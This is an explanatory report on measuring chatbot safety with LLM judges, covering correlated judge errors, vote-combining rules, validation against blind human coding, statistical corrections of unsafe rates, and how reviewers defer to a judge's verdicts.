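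Many of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included a safety dataset and more recent judges. On 300 pairs of replies, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, which made their three votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models made a panel of 11, equivalent to 3.1 independent votes. This panel was right on 71.3% of pairs, but that is only ten more pairs than the three judges got right, and the difference could be chance. Some of the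 shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since the same three judges averaged 92% on a general benchmark.

The number of effective votes measures how much averaging the judges reduces noise, but as Hossain and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, used 21 combinations of model and prompt that amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, and the most similar pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families.

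Combining judges helps least when most of them err in the same direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four judges decide whether 50 medical answers were appropriately uncertain. Compared with the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. The counts for the other three judges were 16 and 3, 12 and 3, and 10 and 4. This leniency was less pronounced when the judges were compared with the most lenient clinician, so it partly reflects which clinician was used as the reference. In safety coding, judges can also make the same errors because they all read the same ambiguous rule in a shared codebook.

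Random inconsistency should be easier to correct by majority vote. When Weng and colleagues reworded their safety policies, different judges' verdicts mostly flipped on different items. For any two judges, fewer than a fifth of the items that flipped for either one flipped for both. Weng and colleagues didn't test whether a panel would be more stable.

Extra votes also don't enlarge the sample, so if five judges produce 5,000 verdicts on the 1,000 replies, the sample size is still 1,000. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant when the test treated every vote as independent, but not when it counted each item once.

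### Rules for combining verdicts

Judges can differ greatly in strictness. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the items, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. The rule for combining their verdicts determines how much each judge's strictness affects the published rate.

An equal-weight mean of three judges' scores includes a third of each judge's error. If a lenient judge scores a reply 3 points too high, the mean rises by 1 point, which can lift an unsafe reply over the cutoff. Keeman and Keeman argue against averaging because their Gemini judge passed many crisis replies that the other two failed. The median is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on how far an outlier is from the other scores. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, uses the median of three judges for this reason.

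The next table shows invented scores for the 1,000 replies, 50 of which are unsafe. Three judges, one strict, one moderate and one lenient, score every reply from 0 to 5, and a score below 2.5 counts as a flag.

| Scores (strict, middling, lenient) | Mean | Unsafe replies | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.3 | 20 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 3.0 | 15 | 15 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 3.7 | 10 | 50 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 4.3 | 5 | 880 |

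The same scores produce very different results depending on the rule for combining them. As an example for a rule that varies by category, suppose the strict judge flags 16 replies for describing a method of self-harm, no other judge flags them, and six are unsafe.

| Rule | Missed unsafe replies | False alarms | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean below 2.5 | 30 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Majority flags | 15 | 20 | 5.5% |
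| Any judge flags | 5 | 70 | 11.5% |
| Any judge for methods, majority for the rest | 9 | 30 | 7.1% |

The mean flags only replies that the lenient judge also flags. When three judges differ only in strictness, the majority verdict is always that of the middle judge, so the other two add nothing. The majority's flag rate is close to the true 5%, but only because its false flags and misses nearly cancel out.

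Flagging a reply when any judge flags it catches the most harm, but false alarms increase as the panel grows. If nine judges err independently and each wrongly flags 4% of safe replies, the rule flags about 292 of the 950 safe ones.

A developer can also set the threshold for rejection between one objection and a majority. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' programs. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. With a threshold of four objections, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But the researchers needed human labels to find the best threshold, and the panel still missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback.

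The "any judge" rule can also favor the chatbot. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested a rule that gave a reply the desirable label if any of three judges did. On small models, this rule made the paper's safety method look better than a majority vote did. The paper used the majority vote for its main results. Developers should choose the rule before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever one makes the chatbot look safest.

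Varying the rule for combining judgments by category makes sense when some errors are much worse than others. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) let any one of three judges impose the "red" label and otherwise followed the majority, which worked best of the four methods it tried. Giving serious errors more weight may not be enough. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary system that scores risk assessments before surgery. Critical items make up 30% of the score, and missing one caps that part at 40%. An otherwise perfect assessment could still get 82 out of 100, so when a critical item is missed, the system also caps the total at 69 and asks for human review.

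Giving more accurate judges more weight has helped little so far. In Kohli's main test, it raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used human labels to set the weights. Hossain and colleagues tried rules that account for shared errors and found none that reliably beat a simple majority vote.

### Using the disagreement

A combined verdict hides whether the judges agreed, so the developer should save every vote and publish each judge's unsafe rate. In the invented example, the judges' rates range from 2.5% to 11.5%, a spread that readers can't see from the majority's 5.5%. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) reports how its five judges split, and 22.6% of their verdicts on harm were four to one.

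Split votes also show where human coding is most useful. Kohli's nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time when they were unanimous and 36.9% when they split. People who reviewed every split item would have seen about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have had to read 68% of the items. The share of split items should be much lower in safety coding, where most replies are plainly safe.

In the invented example, the judges disagree on 90 of the 1,000 replies. One person could code these in about two hours at the pace of the doctors in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study. If that person coded them all correctly, five missed replies and five false alarms would remain. But a person who can see the judges' votes may defer to them.

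A developer with only one judge can run it several times instead. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI for caregivers, takes five verdicts on crisis safety from the same model and uses the variation among them to identify cases for human review. Errors that recur on every run cause no variation, so this method can't flag them.

Even a panel unanimously passes some unsafe replies, like the five in the example. To find them, people also have to code a random sample of the 885 replies that no judge flagged. A sample of 100 would have a 55% chance of missing all five.

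## Checking the judge against human labels and correcting the results

Once people have coded some of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, the developer can use their labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and then correct the reported unsafe rate with those estimates.

A judge's confidence cannot replace human labels, although *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) cites its judge's average confidence of 0.99 as a sign that the verdicts closely follow the study's rubric.

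### Drawing and coding the sample

Researchers should draw the sample at random from the study's outputs, with enough replies from every chatbot and harm category. At least two people who know the codebook should code each reply independently. They should see the user's message and the reply, but not the judge's verdict, the chatbot's name or each other's labels. Each coder should get the replies in a different order, so that order effects don't bias them all in the same way.

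*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) followed most of these steps with two raters and 300 outputs. But the researchers had saved the main judge's individual verdicts for only 97 outputs, so they could check the judge only on those.

A simple random sample works poorly when unsafe replies are rare. If people code 100 of the 1,000 replies about self-harm, they will find about five unsafe ones, and each one the judge misses lowers its estimated sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points takes roughly 60 unsafe replies, which means coding about 1,200 randomly chosen replies. The developer needs another sample of that size for each chatbot or category that gets its own estimate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) checked its judge on 200 responses and acknowledges that most harm categories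 had too few responses for reliable estimates.

The developer can do better by using the judge's verdicts to choose the sample. The judge that raises many false alarms flags 78 of the 1,000 replies, 40 of them correctly, and misses ten unsafe ones. People could code all 78 flagged replies and a random 200 of the 922 that the judge passed, mixed together so that the coders can't tell them apart. If they find two unsafe replies among the 200, the judge probably missed about nine, because each of the 200 represents 4.6 passed replies. The estimated sensitivity is then 40/49, or about 81%, and the estimated unsafe rate is 4.9%.

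This design gives the unsafe rate a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample of the same 278 replies. The sensitivity is still a rough estimate, since finding five unsafe replies among the 200 instead of two would have lowered it to 63%. The weighting is essential because without it the judge would seem to have caught 40 of 42 unsafe replies, or 95%.

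Agreement between the judge and human raters within each category matters too. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person sorted 105 replies by how the model had responded. The judge gave the same label to 35 of the 38 replies that the person considered compliant and 18 of the 21 refusals, but to only 5 of the 27 that the person classed as safe help. The overall agreement of 69% doesn't show this difference. With a single human rater, it's hard to know whether the person or the judge was wrong.

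### Measuring agreement between the coders

The developer should calculate alpha or kappa from the coders' labels before the coders settle their disagreements. If agreement is low, the codebook may be unclear, and comparing the judge with these labels won't be very informative until someone fixes the codebook.

Preparation seems to improve agreement between annotators. For *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, three of the researchers discussed the categories, extended the definitions and picked out examples before labeling 1,000 responses independently. Their alpha was 0.95. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rating the harm in prompts reached a kappa of only 0.55, but the researchers had deliberately chosen borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had gotten wrong, so the comparison is unfair to those annotators. Agreement depends heavily on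 which items people code, so a developer should report it for the random sample rather than for a set of clear examples.

### Accuracy on an old test set

A judge's accuracy on an existing benchmark can be much higher than its accuracy on new replies, so citing it in place of human coding is risky. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that the HarmBench classifier, a judge trained specifically to detect harmful replies, classified about 90% of the 596 replies in its own validation set correctly. On the replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy for plain harmful requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on the chatbot.

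The second study tested whether judges still work when the chatbot, the topic or the method of eliciting harmful replies changes. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five elicitation methods. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful, even if the reply's instructions wouldn't have worked. The researchers labeled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labelers for the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels on whether the reply was harmful.

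The paper tested four specialized judges on a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy varied with the chatbot, the topic, the elicitation method and how these were combined, so no simple adjustment would have corrected the errors. Changing the judges' cutoff for calling a reply harmful wouldn't have helped much either. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

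These errors can inflate a method's attack success rate, the share of requests for which it obtains a harmful reply. Studies often count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the replies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000. If a method collects 1,000 replies to a request and all are safe, the judge still has a 63% chance of flagging at least one. In one of the paper's comparisons, a method that collects up to 10,000 replies per request had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

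### How far the coin flip result reaches

To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so the near-chance accuracy applies only to those replies. The study therefore can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. It also leaves out most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right and which make up most of the replies in this kind of testing.

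This selection can make a decent judge look very inaccurate. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 38 of the 950 safe replies in the running example, and 20 of those replies are flagged by both. The second judge passes 96% of all the safe replies, but only 18 (47%) of the 38 that the first judge wrongly flagged. The four judges in the study could also be much more accurate on ordinary replies than on the ones that people labeled.

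The paper also seems to have swapped two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right, because the paper reports that each higher rating had fewer replies than the one below it. If so, at least 40% of the replies had one of the two lowest ratings, which count as harmless, so 78% can't have been harmful. By these labels, StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the flagged replies in the sample, which is a serious failure regardless of the other four judges' results.

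A judge's accuracy can also carry over to new outputs. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested a judge on an older set of labeled texts and on 900 new outputs from nine models. The judge caught 92% of the hateful texts in both sets, and its overall accuracy rose from 87% to 91%. The published figures imply that its specificity rose from about 82% to 91%. Yet its precision, the share of flagged texts that were hateful, fell from 82% to 79% because hateful texts made up about a quarter of the new set and almost half of the old one. A judge's precision on one set may therefore not apply to another, even if the judge performs just as well.

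### The direction of the errors

Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small open models that received a short prompt asking whether the reply complied with a harmful request. Three people had labeled each of the 596 replies, and the majority label was used. The published results imply that 270 of the replies (45%) were harmful. The table shows the rate of harmful replies each judge would have reported, and that rate after the correction Gao recommends, which multiplies it by the judge's precision.

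| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged | Share flagged × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 3% | 3% |

The trained classifier flagged too many replies, and the prompted models missed many harmful ones. Multiplying a rate by precision can only lower it, so this correction works well for the classifier but makes the prompted models' results slightly worse. Gao acknowledges that it doesn't account for missed harms.

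The prompted models' results may not apply to prompted judges in general, because these models had at most about 7 billion parameters and Gao didn't tune the prompts. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, but ChatGPT did the opposite. The prompted judge in the hate speech study also had more false alarms than misses.

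Even the HarmBench classifier doesn't always err in the same direction. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies. The classifier missed 21 of the 48 replies that a human coder considered harmful and wrongly flagged only six. Gao's study used different replies and different human coding rules, and either could explain the reversal. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of the errors on their own replies, with their own codebook.

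### Correcting the unsafe rate

The judge's flags include the unsafe replies it catches and the safe ones it wrongly flags, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

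Suppose a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 flags 200 of 1,000 replies from a weaker chatbot. The corrected rate of unsafe replies is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. To check this, if 125 replies are unsafe, the judge will on average correctly flag 112.5 of them and wrongly flag 87.5 of the 875 safe ones, for a total of 200.

Of the 200 flags, 112.5 are correct, so the judge's precision is 56.25%. Multiplying the observed 20% flag rate by the precision gives 11.25%. This figure excludes the false alarms, but it also excludes the 12.5 unsafe replies that the judge missed.

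The formula can give a negative rate, which is impossible. If the same judge had flagged only 5% of the replies, the corrected rate would be −6.25%, because a judge with a specificity of 0.90 should flag 10% even if every reply is safe. A result like this usually means that the judge's specificity on these replies is higher than the estimate. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags safe and unsafe replies at the same rate, and no formula can recover the true rate of unsafe replies from its verdicts.

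A judge that flags nothing is another difficult case. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI agents that handle transactions, using a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The judge reported a 0% failure rate for one batch, and the paper argues that such a result puts no limit on the true rate without human data. Human labels make it possible to estimate a limit. For example, if they show that a judge catches 20% of unsafe replies, and it flags none of 1,000 replies, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%.

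### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the developer has judged a limited number of replies and because people have labeled only some. Write *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of judged replies, θ for the corrected rate, and *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity. If the labeled sample has *m*₁ unsafe and *m*₀ safe replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

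[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Suppose people label another 200 random replies from the weaker chatbot and find 25 unsafe. The corrected rate is still 12.5%, but its 95% interval runs from 6.4% to 18.6%. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which widens the interval slightly.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most replies are safe and even a low rate of false alarms produces many flags. If the specificity is 0.87 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate falls from 12.5% to 9.1%. The same change in sensitivity raises it only to 13.0%. Judging more replies doesn't make the specificity estimate more precise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction for 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews, but it estimated the judge's specificity from only 94 human-labeled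 pairs. The judge got three of these wrong, so the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its published intervals by resampling the error rates thousands of times.

The developer could also use the 200 human labels alone, which gives an interval from 7.9% to 17.1%, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculated that with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90 and unlimited judge verdicts, the correction gives a narrower interval than human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 5%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 0.96 or higher. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

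### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Other methods make better use of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate and subtracts the average difference between the judge and the human coders on the labeled replies. In the example, the judge flags 20% of the 200 labeled replies and the coders flag 12.5%, a difference of 7.5 points, so the estimate is 20% − 7.5% = 12.5%.

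A tuned version starts from the human rate instead:

estimate = human rate on the labeled replies + λ × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate on the labeled replies)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. The best value depends on how well the judge tracks the human labels, and here it is about 0.46. The table applies the published variance formulas to the 200 human labels and 1,000 verdicts.

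| Method | Corrected unsafe rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 12.5% | ±6.1 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 12.5% | ±4.9 points |
| Human labels only | 12.5% | ±4.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 12.5% | ±3.7 points |

The tuned method gives the same precision as about 315 human labels without a judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the plain method has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead fits the human and judge labels together while limiting how bad the judge's error rates can be.

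The older correction works even if the labeled replies contain a different share of unsafe ones than the new replies. Suppose half the replies in the developer's existing labeled set are unsafe. With sensitivity and specificity at 0.90, the judge flags 50% of that set, and so do the coders. The average difference is zero, so plain prediction-powered inference leaves the observed 20% unchanged, while the older correction still gives 12.5%. But the older correction requires the judge to err equally often on old and new replies, and the HarmBench classifier's results show that error rates can differ greatly between sets of replies. Labeling a random sample of the new replies and using the tuned method is safer.

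### Comparisons that point the wrong way

Correcting two chatbots' results with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. In the next example, chatbot B often names methods of self-harm while refusing to discuss them, and the judge wrongly labels many of these refusals as unsafe.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
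| Judge's specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Observed unsafe rate | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 12.0% | 18.8% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 12.0% | 8.0% |

B is safer than A, but the judge's rate is 5.8 points higher for B. Correcting both rates with A's error rates widens the gap to 6.8 points. A larger sample would make the developer more confident in this wrong ranking without correcting it.

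*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The intervals for both of these estimates excluded zero. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

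Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and the difference between the models. For the judge in this case, the values were 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which would have been a clear warning against using one correction for both. But a small difference doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe. On math questions, the difference was compatible with zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

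Wan and colleagues found a similar conflict in safety testing. Their human coder judged 4.2% of Llama-2's replies and 5.0% of Llama-3's to be harmful, a difference that could easily be chance. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, mainly because it missed Llama-3's replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it counted Llama-3's refusals to discuss bombs and other weapons as harmful. Only the moderation tool's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who used only the HarmBench classifier could have concluded that Llama-3 was safer, while someone who used only the moderation tool could have concluded that Llama-2 was.

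*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes the same danger in research that uses models to label text. The choice of model or prompt can change or reverse a study's conclusion, and these errors are common even when results are far from the usual threshold for significance. The paper recommends repeating the analysis with several models and prompts. This is a useful check, but it won't catch errors the models share.

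### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a person

The corrections estimate a rate but don't show whether the judge is good enough to replace a human coder. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this, which needs at least three people to label 50 to 100 items. For each person, the researcher checks item by item whether that person or the model agrees better with the other people. The model passes if a statistical test, with a small allowance for the model's lower cost, shows that it does about as well as, or better than, at least half of the people.

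The original test requires the same people to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much alpha changes. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may grow by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.77, as it was for the clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study, it may fall to no lower than about 0.75.

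About 100 items are often enough for this version. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. Results depended more on the task than on the model, so a pass on another task is weak evidence that a model would pass on safety coding.

The DICES-350 dataset contains conversations with chatbots that people from different demographic groups rated for safety. Four of the 11 models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. The raters' overall alpha was 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. Passing shows that a model is about as good as a typical rater from the pool, not that the raters are right. The unsafe rate from a judge that passes may still need correcting.

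### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose the coders catch 45 of the 50 unsafe replies in the running example and wrongly flag 19 of the 950 safe ones. A perfect judge flags only the 50 unsafe replies. The coders labeled 64 replies unsafe, and the judge flags only 45 of those, so its sensitivity seems to be 70%. The correction then raises the estimated share of unsafe replies from 5%, which was right, to 6.4%.

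Human mistakes can be systematic too. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 HarmBench conversations where the majority of human annotators disagreed with the majority of three strong models about the user's intent. It found two recurring kinds of human error, one of which came from reacting to surface signs of harm. The three models also agreed with each other more often than three people did, though shared mistakes may explain part of that. Reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal errors that the people and the models share.

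Gao's study includes an example of such a shared error. Two annotators checked 80 harmful replies that had fooled a judge after Gao added harmless text around them. The annotators disagreed on five, and in two of those cases an opening refusal had misled one annotator, as it had the judges. If most coders made this mistake, the judge would look accurate, and no correction would reveal the problem.

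Human coders sometimes lack the knowledge to decide on a label. In Wan and colleagues' study, one of the researchers did the human labeling and points out that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work but may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country.

These problems don't make the judge's raw rate more trustworthy. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm, and many researchers leave that decision to the judge. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Human coding at least makes the decision visible. The developer can improve the labels by having an expert recheck a random sample of the replies on which the coders and the judge disagree, and another sample of those on which they agree. Only the second sample can reveal errors that the coders and the judge share.

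Some replies have no single right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that people can reasonably rate the same item differently because they interpret the instructions differently, including for toxicity and threats to physical safety. Forcing coders to choose one label hides this ambiguity. If 50 of the 1,000 replies are clearly unsafe and another 20 suggest holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm, the developer can report an unsafe rate of 5% under a lenient reading of the codebook and 7% under a strict one. The judge's sensitivity and specificity will also differ between the two readings, so each rate needs its own correction.

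## Keeping human reviewers from deferring to the judge

Human labels can test a judge only if people assign them without seeing its verdicts. If developers instead show people the verdicts and ask them to fix the mistakes, which may seem like less work, automation bias can make a poor judge look good.

### Following the machine and missing what it misses

Research on automation bias began with studies of people supervising automated systems such as autopilots and alarms. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, brought together research on complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works, and research on people who take a system's advice when it is wrong. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with monitoring for their attention.

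In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. In safety coding, a reviewer might agree that a harmless reply is unsafe because the judge flagged it, or skim past a description of a self-harm method because the judge did not flag it. Here, "automation bias" covers both failures, since either one puts the judge's error into the human labels.

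People don't defer to machines in every setting. In later experiments on public decisions, participants assessed teachers after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's. But they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. People who review chatbot replies might be similarly selective, for example by accepting a verdict of "safe" more readily for a chatbot they already trust. This is another reason to hide the chatbot's name from them.

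### What happens when annotators see a model's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main task used 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people labeled each quote using a codebook with 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three people chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels, and others worked without them.

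The groups that worked alone chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested for the same quotes. The groups that saw the suggestions, including one that knew they came from AI, chose 81–87% of them.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded from the data. People applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes without the suggestions and to 19 with them. The task has no agreed right answers, so nobody can say how many of the extra labels were wrong, and GPT-4 may have noticed things that people had overlooked. But labels from people who have seen GPT-4's suggestions are not an independent check on GPT-4.

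The suggestions didn't save time either. People spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's, although the longer times include answering an extra question about how good the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers.

A model's suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 alone and 0.72 with suggestions. The study was very small, with four experts and four interviews, but agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

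An earlier stage of the same study shows how people can miss what a model misses. Four experts drew up a list of topics, working in pairs. The pair who had seen GPT-4's list came up with 12 topics, and the pair who hadn't came up with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that were missing from GPT-4's list, such as policing and surveillance. With only two experts in each group, the difference in length could reflect personal style. Still, the experts who had the model's list mostly grouped or removed its topics instead of adding their own.

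### How often people accept wrong suggestions

Measuring how often people accept errors requires a task with known answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors.

| Planted error | Share of participants who caught it |
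|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented digits | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or type of emission | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The last row matters most for safety coding. A judge is unlikely to make typing errors, but it may well misapply an exception in the codebook. Its verdict will then look plausible to anyone who doesn't know the rule well.

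All the participants saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without them. Many may have missed the errors in the last row because they didn't understand the definitions. In one table, the suggested figure was correct only because of a technical rule, and just 21% of participants handled it correctly. Some of the errors therefore reflect a lack of knowledge rather than deference, and hiding the suggestions wouldn't have prevented them.

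### When suggestions help

Other evidence is more favorable to showing people a model's labels. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that students who saw suggestions were more accurate and agreed with each other more than those who didn't. Two groups accepted between 68% and 73% of the suggestions, and these rates barely changed over time, so the students didn't seem to become less critical. They also corrected many wrong suggestions. However, a steady acceptance rate doesn't rule out deference from the start, and people who see the same suggestions tend to agree more, whether or not the suggestions are right.

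A model can also catch human mistakes. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to recheck 100 human labels describing research papers, and judged 26 wrong even though they had passed a human quality check. But the recheck relied on the model's output, so some of the 26 corrections may reflect deference to the model.

Whether to show reviewers the model's suggestions therefore depends on what the labels are for. Suggestions may help if the developer already trusts the model and just wants good labels. But they make the labels unsuitable for testing whether the model can be trusted, because the labels are no longer independent of the model.

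### Why agreement after exposure is circular

Testing a judge against labels from people who have seen its suggestions can inflate its score. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human reference labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.47 when the reference labels came from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when they came from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the score rose only because people who had seen the suggestions chose labels closer to GPT-4's.

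The same thing can happen with the 1,000 replies about self-harm. The judge that raises many false alarms flags 78 replies, 38 of them wrongly, and misses ten of the 50 unsafe ones, so it makes 48 errors. Suppose reviewers see its verdicts, correct some of the errors and leave the correct verdicts alone. The table shows how the judge would score if the developer treated the reviewers' labels as the truth.

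| Errors that reviewers correct | Agreement with the judge | Kappa | Judge's apparent sensitivity | Unsafe rate from the reviewers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 95.2% | 0.60 | 80% | 5.0% |
| Half of each kind | 97.6% | 0.82 | 92% | 6.4% |
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 7.8% |

The judge looks better when reviewers check it less carefully. Correcting the unsafe rate for the judge's sensitivity and specificity doesn't fix this, because both are estimated from those reviewers' labels. In the middle row, the correction gives 6.4%, the same figure the reviewers reached.

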